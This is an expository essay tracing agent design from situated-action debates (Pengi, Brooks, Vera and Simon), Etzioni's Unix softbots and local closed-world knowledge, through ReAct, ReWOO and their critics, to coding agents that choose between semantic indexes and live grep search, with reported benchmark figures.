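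Pengi fits this definition. Agre and Chapman had argued that role-based categories such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing" are unlike traditional symbols. Vera and Simon reply that this one stands for any bee that the penguin is chasing, and that English words such as "this" and "she" are symbols even though what they refer to also changes. They also point out that Pengi's markers exist inside the program, not on the screen. Brooks's robots turn sonar readings into a map of distances and calculate a motor command from it, so Vera and Simon call them "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

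To show that a symbol system can act in a situated way, they use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by keeping a list of unfinished goals in memory and never looks at the pegs, so it fails if someone moves a disk. Another program keeps no such list and instead looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it if it can. If other disks block the move, it tries to move the largest of them out of the way instead.

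With three disks on peg A and peg C as the target, this program first looks at the large disk, finds the middle one in the way, and then finds the small one on top of that. It moves the small disk to C and looks again. The middle disk is now free, so the program moves it to B. The next look shows that only the small disk, on C, is blocking the large one, so the program moves the small disk to B and the large disk to C. The remaining three moves follow in the same way. If someone rearranges the disks halfway through, the program continues from the new position.

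Vera and Simon report that newcomers to the puzzle often use some form of the looking strategy and tend to move towards planning as they gain skill. The strategy people most often discover for themselves is a memorised rhythm of moves, which fails as soon as someone interferes. Looking also has limits outside puzzles. Jill Larkin studied people making coffee, a task in which the equipment usually shows what to do next. Of the 100 errors she observed, 70 occurred because the display hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

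Vera and Simon also criticised Suchman's account of plans. She had written that a canoeist who plans a course through rapids will abandon the plan once in the water and rely on skill. They answered that an expert leaves the planned course to avoid a rock and then returns to it, and that a good course reduces the number of emergencies. In their view, most plans are strategies that make each action depend on current information.

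Suchman replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Much of Suchman's disagreement with Vera and Simon is about what counts as a plan. She had objected in 1985 to the idea that plans "prescribe action at whatever level of detail one might imagine". A strategy that leaves each step to be decided on the spot does not prescribe action in that sense, and is close to her own picture of a plan as a map. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she later rejected the reading of her work as a contest between planned and unplanned action, and described planning as itself a situated activity. Vera and Simon were therefore wrong to attribute to her the view that plans have no causal effect on action, although some of her sentences about canoeing can be read that way.

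Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected on different grounds, rejecting the assumption that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols that people create. His objection bears on theories of the mind, but does not affect whether Pengi meets Vera and Simon's definition. Pengi plainly does, but the definition is so broad that the information in DNA also qualifies as symbolic, so meeting it reveals little about how a machine works. The definition also leaves open how much an agent should store and how often it should look at the world, which an engineer has to decide. Vera and Simon come close to their opponents on this question, since they accept that an agent acting in real time must keep its internal representation simple and correct it continually by checking the world.

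### Etzioni's software robots

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots*, published in *AI Magazine* in 1993. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that an operating system or a database is such an environment, so the agents don't need hardware bodies. Experiments there cost less and need less specialised skill than experiments with mobile robots, and they let researchers work on higher-level problems instead of problems with cameras and motors. Etzioni called such a software agent a softbot, short for "software robot".

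With Daniel Weld, Keith Golden and others, he built softbots for Unix, an operating system that people control by typing commands. A softbot used some commands to act, such as `mv`, which moves a file, and others to observe, such as `ls`, which lists the contents of a directory. Coding agents still list directories when they search for a file. A user gave the softbot a goal, and it worked out which commands would achieve it.

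A conventional planner needed a complete description of the world before it started, and nobody could give a softbot a list of every file on every machine it might reach. The planners that Etzioni's group built could therefore include a search for missing information as a step in the plan. If the goal was to print a report whose location was unknown, the softbot planned a search, carried it out, and used the result to complete the print command. The planning language distinguished commands that change a fact from commands that only report it, and goals to bring something about from goals to find something out. Without these distinctions, a planner asked which file is called report.txt could satisfy the goal by giving that name to some other file.

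This freedom to look led to a new problem. A softbot has seen only a small part of its world, so it cannot sensibly make the conventional planner's closed-world assumption that any fact missing from its records is false. The softbot treated missing facts as unknown, so it had to look them up. But a search that finds nothing leaves no fact to record. Suppose the softbot lists a directory and does not see budget.txt. It can record the files it saw, but not every name it did not see, because there are infinitely many. Its records still do not show whether budget.txt is there, so it may list the directory again, or use another command that reports the same thing. A planner that tries one approach after another can repeat such looks many times.

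Golden, Etzioni and Weld dealt with this in a planner called XII, described in *Omnipotence without Omniscience* (1994). XII recorded facts about the world and which parts of the world it knew completely. They called the second kind of record local closed-world knowledge. In their notation, LCW(φ) means that the agent knows, for every object, whether the description φ is true of it. After listing a directory called /reports, the softbot can record LCW(f is in /reports). It can then conclude that any file missing from its list is not in /reports, though the file may be in another directory.

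| Event | What the softbot has on record | Its answer on whether budget.txt is in /reports |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing about /reports | Unknown, so it must look |
| It lists /reports and finds a.txt and b.txt | Both files, and that the list is complete | No, without another look |
| It moves c.txt into /reports | All three files, and that the list is complete | No, without another look |
| A colleague saves budget.txt in /reports | The same as before | Still no, which is now wrong |

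The same knowledge lets the softbot achieve a goal such as "print every file in /reports", because it can tell when it has printed them all.

The softbot's own actions could also make its information incomplete, and the planner had rules for detecting this. Suppose the softbot had recorded the size of every file in /reports, then moved in c.txt, whose size it had never recorded. It would still have a complete list of names but not of sizes, so it would have to drop the claim that its list of sizes was complete. Because these rules were cautious, the softbot sometimes discarded a claim that was still true and looked again unnecessarily. In *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997), Etzioni, Golden and Weld reported that the method cut the number of actions their softbot took by a factor of one hundred.

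That saving depends on the records being correct. The colleague's file in the last row of the table makes them wrong, and the softbot's rules cannot detect the error because no action of the softbot caused it. One more listing would have found the file, but the method was designed to avoid such repeated listings. Brooks had advised robots to sense the world often enough. Local closed-world knowledge lets an agent tell precisely when sensing again would add nothing, provided that nobody else has changed anything in the meantime.

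Robot builders were meanwhile combining planning and quick reaction in layers. Chapman had dismissed this combination in 1989, arguing that planning took too much computation and reaction was too short-sighted for the two to be useful even together. Phoenix, one of the systems that Vera and Simon describe, fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers had reflexes that moved them away from flames within seconds, while a separate component made plans that could take hours to carry out. One version of Navlab, a driverless vehicle, followed the road with a neural network and passed control to a map-based navigator when it had to choose a turn. By 1997 Peter Bonasso and colleagues were describing a three-layer design called 3T, in which the middle layer selected and sequenced quick reactions to carry out the steps of a plan. Layers could also have conflicting information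 about the world. In Phoenix, a bulldozer's reflexes could move it out of danger without updating the planning component, which kept relying on the old position until its next routine check.

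## ReAct and the return of the loop, 2022 to 2024

Etzioni's softbot could use a command only after a person had described it in a special planning language, and Agre and Chapman had to wire Pengi's responses by hand. A large language model needs less of this preparation because it has learned from a great deal of ordinary text about files, kitchens and shops. By 2022 researchers were using such models in two mostly separate ways. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but because it looks nothing up, one invented fact can spoil every later step. Other researchers had models choose actions in games and on websites, usually with little written reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting", combined the two approaches. Shunyu Yao was then a Princeton doctoral student interning at Google.

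### The method and its stopping rule

In its main form, ReAct works through the prompt alone. The prompt opens with a handful of solved examples, in which a person worked through a task and typed out their thoughts, their actions and what came back. The new task follows, and the model continues the text in the same pattern:

1. The harness sends the model the solved examples, the new task and everything recorded on that task so far.
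2. The model writes a thought, usually a sentence or two of free text, and then an action.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the transcript as an observation.
4. The cycle repeats until the model writes an action called "finish", which contains its answer, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

To answer questions, the model had two other actions, both on Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if no page matched. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools weak so that the model would have to find the right passage by reasoning.

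One of the solved examples in the ReAct paper is a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the Colorado orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | An episode of mountain building in Colorado |
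| 2 | This does not mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The elevation of the High Plains is still missing | Search for "High Plains" | The name refers to two distinct regions |
| 4 | The American region is the right one | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the answer | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | None |

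The first thought is a small plan that does not allow for two regions with the same name. The fourth step deals with that problem when it comes up. A person wrote this example, so it shows the behaviour the researchers wanted and is not evidence of what the model did.

Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions from A, the commands that the environment accepts, to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. If cₜ is the transcript at step t, a command aₜ and the resulting observation oₜ₊₁ extend it to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). A thought âₜ extends it to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), because a thought changes nothing outside the transcript and returns no observation.

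ReAct chooses each action based on its whole history, including its thoughts. It writes thoughts down because going directly from a long history to the right action may be too hard. In one game, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink, although the transcript already showed that the sink did not contain one.

For question answering, the model wrote a thought before every action. In games that might take dozens of moves, it decided when to write one. The limit was seven steps for one set of questions and five for another, because longer runs did not improve the results. Only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer in the first set, and 1.33% in the second, used every step allowed.

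### Tests on questions and claims

HotpotQA questions require information from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, a system must mark claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, received the question or claim without any passages. To find out which part of ReAct mattered, Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts, the actions or both from the solved examples and ran the model on each version. The HotpotQA score is the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer exactly, and the FEVER score is the percentage of correct verdicts.

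| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Thoughts only (chain of thought) | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Thoughts only, majority answer of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the majority answer if ReAct gives none | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority answer, then ReAct if no answer wins half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on each test. The benefit of looking things up was less clear. ReAct did slightly worse on HotpotQA than a model that answered directly from memory, but better on FEVER. The combinations scored highest, but still far below the best specially trained systems, which scored 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

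The error analysis explains the mixed result. Yao and colleagues randomly sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs each from ReAct and chain of thought, and labelled them by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Among the correct answers, 14% of the chain-of-thought runs relied on invented facts or reasoning, against 6% for ReAct.

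Faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The model often got stuck and repeated the same thoughts and actions. Jonsson and Backstrom's replanning agent could also repeat itself, but it saw only the present state, whereas ReAct could see its whole history. ReAct's researchers suspected that the cause of its repetition was always choosing the most probable next word, but they did not test this.

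One example in the ReAct paper shows the benefit of looking up current information. The question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset's answer was written. Of the methods compared, only ReAct found the new figure. The version with actions but no thoughts had the same access to Wikipedia and did not find it. An exact-match score counts the up-to-date answer as an error.

### Tests in a simulated house and a shop

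ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household. The player types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" to complete one of six types of task, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 moves. For each type of task, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games and made six prompts, one from each ordered pair, so the examples were always of the same type as the game the model had to play.

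The ReAct paper compared its agent with BUTLER, which had learned by imitating about 100,000 expert games for each type of task. The scores are success rates on 134 games that none of the agents had seen.

| Agent | Average over prompts (%) | Best result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BUTLER | Not given | 37 (best of 8) |
| Actions only | Not given | 45 (best of 6) |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 48 | 53 (best of 6) |
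| ReAct | 57 | 71 (best of 6) |

The 34-point gain in the paper's abstract is the gap between ReAct's best prompt and BUTLER. The 26-point gap between ReAct and the version without thoughts is more informative, since the two share a model and examples. ReAct's worst prompt reached 48%, still above the best result without thoughts. But in games with two objects to move, the best prompts with and without thoughts both scored 41%. Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret had done much better than BUTLER with a small language model trained on 3,553 games, but the ReAct paper left out their system because it had trained on all six types of task together.

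The row for restricted thoughts comes from a test of what the thoughts need to contain. The test imitates Inner Monologue, a 2022 robot system by Wenlong Huang and colleagues that fed descriptions of the scene back to a language model. In this version the model could write only about its current goal and the subgoal it still had to complete. It could not note that a subgoal was finished, choose the next one or reason about where an object was likely to be. Its best result was 18 points below ReAct's. The model often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal and had trouble guessing where to look.

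WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where an agent has to buy an item that fits a written request. Given one solved example, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 test requests, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. A system trained on human shopping sessions succeeded on 29.1%, or 28.7% with reinforcement learning (training by reward) added, and human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

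These figures depend on the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld games with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. But in the table that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) published with their code, GPT-3 scored lower than PaLM on FEVER (54 against 62.2) and WebShop (35.8 against 40).

### ReAct and situated action compared

ReAct does not cite Suchman, Agre, Chapman or Brooks, although it looks like a return to the ideas of the 1980s. Yao and colleagues cite the psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria on inner speech and Alan Baddeley on working memory, and they name Inner Monologue as the closed-loop system they build on. In his doctoral thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), Yao thanks the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths for pointing him to Newell and Simon. One chapter relates language models to production systems, which are programs made of condition-action rules.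 If anything, Yao placed his agents in the tradition of Simon, who had argued in 1993 that Pengi was an ordinary symbol system.

Indirect influence is possible even without a citation, because the cycle of observation and action was common in agent research by 2022. But this record does not establish descent. It better supports a resemblance, which is stronger in some features than in others.

| | Pengi | Brooks's robots | ReAct |
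|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | None | No list of steps, though one layer of Allen held on to a chosen destination | None fixed beforehand, but thoughts often contain a plan, which stays in the transcript |
| Stored model of the world | None, apart from markers on things in view | No central model, though Toto kept a map of landmarks | No separate model, but old observations stay in the transcript |
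| Memory of the past | Almost none | A few registers and timers | Everything since the task began |
| Stated goals | None, since the wiring implies them | None, since the layers imply them | A sentence in English, often repeated in thoughts |
| Prior knowledge | Hand-wired responses for one video game | Hand-built links from sensors to motors | General knowledge from training, plus solved examples |

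ReAct resembles the older systems on the first two points but differs greatly on the rest. Like Pengi, it has no counter that advances it to the next step, but it does keep a transcript. It could therefore have helped the pair at Suchman's copier who had already made their loose sheets, as long as the transcript included that step. Prior knowledge may be the largest difference. PaLM could predict from its training that a desk lamp is probably on a desk, and the test with restricted thoughts suggests that much of ReAct's success in ALFWorld came from using such knowledge.

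ReAct also observes for a different reason, which is to get information it lacks, whereas Brooks wanted his robots to sense often because offices change while a robot is thinking. In this respect ReAct is more like Etzioni's softbot searching for a file than Allen backing away from a visitor. ALFWorld stays still between moves, and a Wikipedia page is unlikely to change during a five-step search, so ReAct's tests provide little evidence about how well an agent copes when something else changes the world. That ability was the main point in favour of situated robots.

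### Written thoughts as directions

ReAct's thoughts have the right form to serve as plans as communication, an idea that Agre and Chapman had described but not implemented. A typical thought is to check the cabinets one by one, starting with the first. It doesn't specify what to do with a closed cabinet or when to stop, so the model has to work these out from its observations.

Yao and colleagues also showed a person directing the agent by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed after writing a false thought. When a person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a later thought, the agent changed course and finished the task. This is a single demonstration, but it resembles Agre and Chapman's test with walking directions.

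The comparison holds only if the model uses its thoughts, which ReAct's main critics challenged. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) altered the solved examples in the ALFWorld prompts and measured the effect. They tested four newer models, with 134 games for each of two versions of GPT-3.5 and 60 each for GPT-4 and Claude Opus.

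| Change to the two solved examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

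The stock phrase advised the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and contained nothing about the task. Three of the models did about as well or better with it. All three also did better when the example thoughts came in one block before the first action instead of between actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. They attribute it to the similarity between the examples and the task, which lets the model imitate a solution it has just read. They also found that after GPT-3.5 Instruct wrote a thought, its next command was invalid 40% of the time. This fits poorly with the idea of plan as communication, because the agent often failed to carry out its own directions.

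The last row shows a large drop for every model. Other parts of the case are weaker. Claude Opus, the best of the four, fell from 56.6% to 30% when a stock phrase replaced the thoughts, so their content did affect its performance. Verma and colleagues write that one mismatched example reduces performance significantly, but two of the four models held steady, and GPT-4's drop from 23.3% to 16.6% amounts to four of the 60 games. All four models also started well below the 71% and 78.4% that PaLM and GPT-3 had achieved, perhaps because prompts written for one model work poorly with another.

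Mismatched examples can leave out commands the model needs, but that cannot be the whole reason they lowered success. The original prompt has no list of commands, so the examples also taught the model what it could type. A model that has seen only games about putting things down has never seen the command for heating an egg. Heating examples do include picking an object up and putting it down, yet when GPT-3.5 Instruct received them for a simple placing task, its success fell from 18% to zero. When it received examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success fell from 52% to 9%.

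None of this counts against the loop itself, because the model still received an observation after each action in every version, and only the example text differed. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) added WebShop and newer models, including GPT-4o, in a later version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, and reached the same conclusions. They also note that moving all the thoughts to the start is possible only because ALFWorld does not change by itself. In a changing environment, a thought written beforehand could not refer to what happened later.

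### ReWOO: planning before looking

If a model can do without thoughts between actions, it might also do without observations between them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ReWOO* ("reasoning without observation") with a plan-first agent, which fixes its sequence of steps before it acts. A planner, which is a language model, writes the whole plan at once, with a numbered blank for each step's result. Workers then run the tools and fill in the blanks, and a later step can use an earlier blank as its input. Finally, a solver, also a language model, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

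The aim was to save text. Let F be the length of the fixed prompt, made up of the instructions, the question and the solved examples, and let r be the length of each step's thought, action and observation. Over k steps, an agent like ReAct sends about

kF + r × k(k − 1)/2

tokens to the model, because every call repeats the fixed prompt and all the earlier steps. With F = 1,500, r = 200 and k = 5, that makes 7,500 + 2,000 = 9,500. ReWOO calls the model only twice, once to plan and once to solve, and only the planner needs the examples. If 1,200 of the 1,500 tokens are examples, it sends 1,500 + 300 + 5 × 200 = 2,800.

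On HotpotQA, ReAct used 9,795 tokens per question and ReWOO used 1,986, both with GPT-3.5 Turbo. ReWOO was also slightly more accurate, at 42.4% to 40.8%, as judged by GPT-4 rather than by exact match. Across six public tests, Xu and colleagues report an average token saving of 64% and an accuracy gain of 4.4 points. The 64% is for all six tests pooled, and HotpotQA dominates the pool. The average of the six separate savings is about 51%, and the accuracy figures in their table average to a gain of 2.6 points.

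ReWOO lost less accuracy than ReAct when tools failed, even though it cannot change its plan. When the researchers made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct tended to try one tool, then another, then the first again until it filled its context window. ReWOO ran its plan to the end, and the solver could then answer from its own knowledge. But changing the plan could not have helped in this test, because every tool was broken.

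A plan-first agent is weaker when a step succeeds but returns an unexpected result. For example, ReWOO may plan to search Wikipedia for a person and then extract the person's age from the result. If the page does not give the age, the second step still runs, with nothing to extract. A looping agent could notice this and search elsewhere. In samples of 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each method, Xu and colleagues found unhelpful tool results in 29 of ReWOO's runs and 20 of ReAct's. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's runs and 51 of ReWOO's, and 18 of ReAct's runs had hit GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens.

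Planning without looking also works poorly when the agent knows little about its surroundings. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an ALFWorld game in which the agent must put a vase in a safe. The room contains 27 places, including 12 shelves and 5 drawers, and the description does not show which holds a vase. The planner would have to include a visit to each of the 26 places other than the safe. A looping agent could stop at the first vase, after about 13 or 14 visits on average if every place were equally likely to hold it.

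### What later agents kept and dropped

Later agents kept the alternation of model and environment, the growing transcript and usually some written reasoning before an action, but mostly dropped the solved examples. Coding agents now work from instructions and tool descriptions, and they end a task by replying without a tool call instead of using "finish". Research on ALFWorld shows the same change. The agent in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) follows the ReAct pattern with a full history and a limit of 25 steps, but its starting prompt has rules and no solved games, and the harness lists the available actions at every turn. *HiPER* (2026), which trains agents by reinforcement learning, also uses a ReAct prompt without examples, but includes only the most recent observations and actions.

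The critics' objection about similar examples therefore applies less to these agents than to the original, but it remains relevant, since *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) still gives each method one solved game chosen to match the type of task. Scores from different papers are also not directly comparable, because prompt details can change them. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that including a list of valid actions in the prompt shifts success rates by roughly 10 to 20% in ALFWorld and in a science game.

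Much of ReWOO's token saving no longer matters either. Most of ReAct's extra tokens on HotpotQA were repeated examples, which later agents no longer send, and reusing earlier computation has reduced the computation needed for the remaining repetition. Context windows are also far larger than GPT-3.5's. Plan-first designs survived for other reasons, including protection against hostile text that an agent might read while working.

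Some agents also planned within the loop. In *ReflAct* (2025), an agent that wrote one plan at the start and then acted without further thoughts did about as well as ReAct, or slightly better, when the model was as strong as GPT-4o. *ReflAct*'s method, which has the agent compare its state with its goal at each step, raised the ALFWorld success rate by a relative 36.4% over ReAct. Stating only the goal or the state did worse than ReAct, much as the restricted thoughts had in 2022. *HiPER* has a prompt for plan-and-execute agents that tells the agent to keep a short-term subgoal and reconsider it after every observation. The subgoal guides the next action without committing the agent to a fixed sequence.

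## Coding agents that search live files, 2024 to 2026

A software repository, the collection of files that make up a program, changes while an agent works in it, unlike the settings in which ReAct was tested. The agent edits the files, and colleagues may be editing them too. Developers have had to decide whether a coding agent should find the code it needs by searching the current files or by consulting an index built beforehand.

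### Finding code through an index

Suppose a developer asks the agent from the earlier repair where the program turns away old logins. The answer is a function in auth.ts called checkExpiry, which does not contain the words "old" or "turn away". Semantic search, which matches text by meaning, can still find it:

1. Before any question arrives, a program splits every file into chunks, for example one function each.
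2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
3. The program stores each vector in an index, along with the chunk's text, file name and line numbers.
4. When the agent searches, the same model turns its query into a vector.
5. The search tool returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's, and the harness adds them to the transcript.

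A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for a query vector q and a chunk vector c is q·c / (|q| |c|). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an example with only two numbers per vector, the query is (0.8, 0.6), checkExpiry is (0.6, 0.8) and an invoicing function is (0.6, −0.8). All three have length 1, so checkExpiry scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the invoicing function scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

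Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, list its usual weaknesses. Splitting files into chunks can cut a function in half. A large repository has many similarly worded chunks, so the right one may be buried among near matches. Tracing code to its dependencies requires exact names, but similarity search gives only approximate matches.

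### Finding code by searching the files

The other method needs no preparation. The agent has a tool that lists files whose names fit a pattern (often called glob), a tool that finds every line containing a given piece of text (grep), and a tool that reads a file. To answer the same question, it might:

1. list the files with "auth" in their names, and get auth.ts and auth.test.ts;
2. search for "expired", and get nothing useful;
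3. search for "expir", and get the line in auth.ts where checkExpiry begins;
4. read that part of auth.ts;
5. search for "checkExpiry" to find the code that calls it.

The agent chose the third step because the second failed. Developers call this agentic search because the model decides what to look for and when it has found enough. It is a simple form of re-observation, since each search runs on the current files.

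### What an edit does to the index

An index records the repository as it was when the program last processed it. If the agent then moves `checkExpiry` to another file and a colleague adds a second function, `expireIdleSessions`, the index will include neither change until the program processes the repository again.

| Event | An index search for code that rejects old logins returns | A text search for "expir" returns |
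|---|---|---|
| A program builds the index | checkExpiry in auth.ts, lines 38 to 46 | auth.ts |
| The agent moves checkExpiry to session.ts | auth.ts, lines 38 to 46, which now hold other code | session.ts |
| A colleague adds expireIdleSessions to api.ts | The same as before | session.ts and api.ts |
| The program processes the changed files again | Both functions in their present places | session.ts and api.ts |

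The mistake in the second row is easy to catch, because an agent that opens auth.ts will find that the function is gone. The mistake in the third row is harder to catch, because the new function is missing from the results and nothing prompts the agent to look for it. Similarly, nothing prompted Etzioni's softbot to list /reports again after a colleague saved a file there.

Keeping an index current takes fairly little compute, since the program needs to process only the chunks that changed. But somebody has to run the indexing system, and the index always lags somewhat behind edits. The lag is a bigger problem with a coding agent than with a human programmer, because the agent may edit a file and search for the changed code a few seconds later.

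### Why Claude Code dropped its index

Very early versions of Anthropic's Claude Code searched an index built with a ready-made embedding model from Voyage. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from when Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's latest model, the developer Boris Cherny recalls that this "worked pretty well". His team tried several other search tools and settled on glob and grep, letting the model search as many times as it needed.

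Cherny gives three reasons for choosing live search over an index. Live search outperformed everything else "by a lot", which surprised him. The index also added complexity, because "the code drifts out of sync". Finally, a company that stores an index of its private code with an outside provider is exposed if that provider is hacked. He accepts that live search takes more time and uses more tokens.

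The evidence for the first reason is weak. When the interviewers asked which benchmark he meant, Cherny answered, "There's some internal benchmarks also, but mostly vibes." He gave no scores and did not describe the tasks. The team had also compared live search with an off-the-shelf embedding model, which is little evidence of how one trained for the purpose would perform. Most Claude Code users were paying by usage at the time, so a method that used more tokens did not hurt Anthropic's income. The other two reasons do not depend on any benchmark. A company could reduce the security risk by keeping the index on its own machines, but it would still have to update the index as the code changed.

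Later retellings were harsher about the index than Cherny was. *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (jxnl.co, 2025) says the Claude Code team found it "disappointing". Cline, another coding-agent company, also chose not to index its users' code, for similar reasons. It says code changes constantly and is often a company's most sensitive property.

*Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*, published on jxnl.co, reports an account by Colin Flaherty, formerly of the coding-tool company Augment, of an agent that reached the top of the leaderboard on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents to fix. His team tried adding embedding search but found that search quality was not what limited the agent's performance. The agent kept trying different searches until it found the code, which made up for its simple tools. Flaherty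 cautions that the repositories in SWE-bench Verified are smaller than many commercial ones, and that a good engineer could solve 90% of the problems in under an hour. He expects embeddings to matter more for large codebases and for loosely worded material such as chat messages.

### Measurements in favour of an index

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, trained its own embedding model. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Jain et al. (2025), all at Cursor, report that adding semantic search to grep made answers to questions about code 12.5% more accurate on average (6.5% to 23.5%, depending on the model). If this gain is relative, as it appears to be, an agent that was right half the time would be right about 56% of the time.

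Cursor also ran a trial with two groups of users, one whose agent had semantic search and one whose agent did not. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had semantic search, and 2.6% more in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Without semantic search, dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2%. These effects are small partly because many requests need no searching. Cursor sells the product being tested, and its post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The trial has one advantage over laboratory comparisons, which is that it took place in users' own repositories, so the results include any harm from stale entries.

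Rogut (2026), in *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code*, added semantic search to Claude Code and measured which files it read on 50 tasks. Kuba Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells a database for storing semantic search indexes and has Cursor as a customer. Human annotators had marked the files that each task required. About 65% of the files Claude Code read with its usual tools were required, compared with 87% when it had semantic search and a limit of 50 lines per read. The limit alone raised the figure to about 80%, so most of the gain came from reading less at a time. With its usual tools, Claude Code found the largest share of the required files because it read so widely.

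In Rogut's tasks, semantic search did better when related pieces of code used different words for the same behaviour, while text search did better once the agent had a good name to follow from file to file. In one illustrative example, text search and file reading took 6,314 tokens and the index returned its answer in 424, though the second figure excludes building and updating the index.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using four language models and 720 questions about 15 Python projects. One agent had a semantic index. The other searched live files through a sub-agent, a second model run that searches in its own context window and returns only a short result. Another language model graded the answers, and its verdicts agreed substantially with those of three software engineers on a sample of 800.

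| Model | Correct with index (%) | Correct with live search (%) | Cost per correct answer, index / live | Median time, index / live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4 | 42.8 | $0.21 / $0.44 | 329 s / 106 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 44.2 | $1.05 / $1.53 | 400 s / 152 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 39.7 | $0.18 / $0.86 | 101 s / 262 s |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8 | 58.2 | $0.01 / $0.29 | 42 s / 105 s |

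Across all four models, 65.2% of answers were correct with the index and 46.2% with live search. Much of that 19-point gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash, and the gap averages about 9 points for the other three. The index was cheaper with every model but slower with two.

The handover to the sub-agent explains much of the result. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues traced 41.8% of the live-search agent's failures to this handover, and these failures usually ended in a fluent, confident and wrong answer. An agent that reads its own search results does not have this problem, so the study compares two complete designs and does not isolate the effect of searching live files. The study also cites SWE-Explore, a 2026 comparison in which exploring the files beat conventional retrieval at finding the lines a fix needed.

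Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found that text search had an advantage in a different task, answering 116 questions about long past conversations. When the harness put the search results straight into the transcript, grep beat vector search for every pairing of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. The harness mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. When the harness saved the results to a file for the model to open, vector search won in half the pairings. Searching conversations is a poor proxy for searching code, and the researchers' own harness gave the model some vector-search results at the start even in its grep runs.

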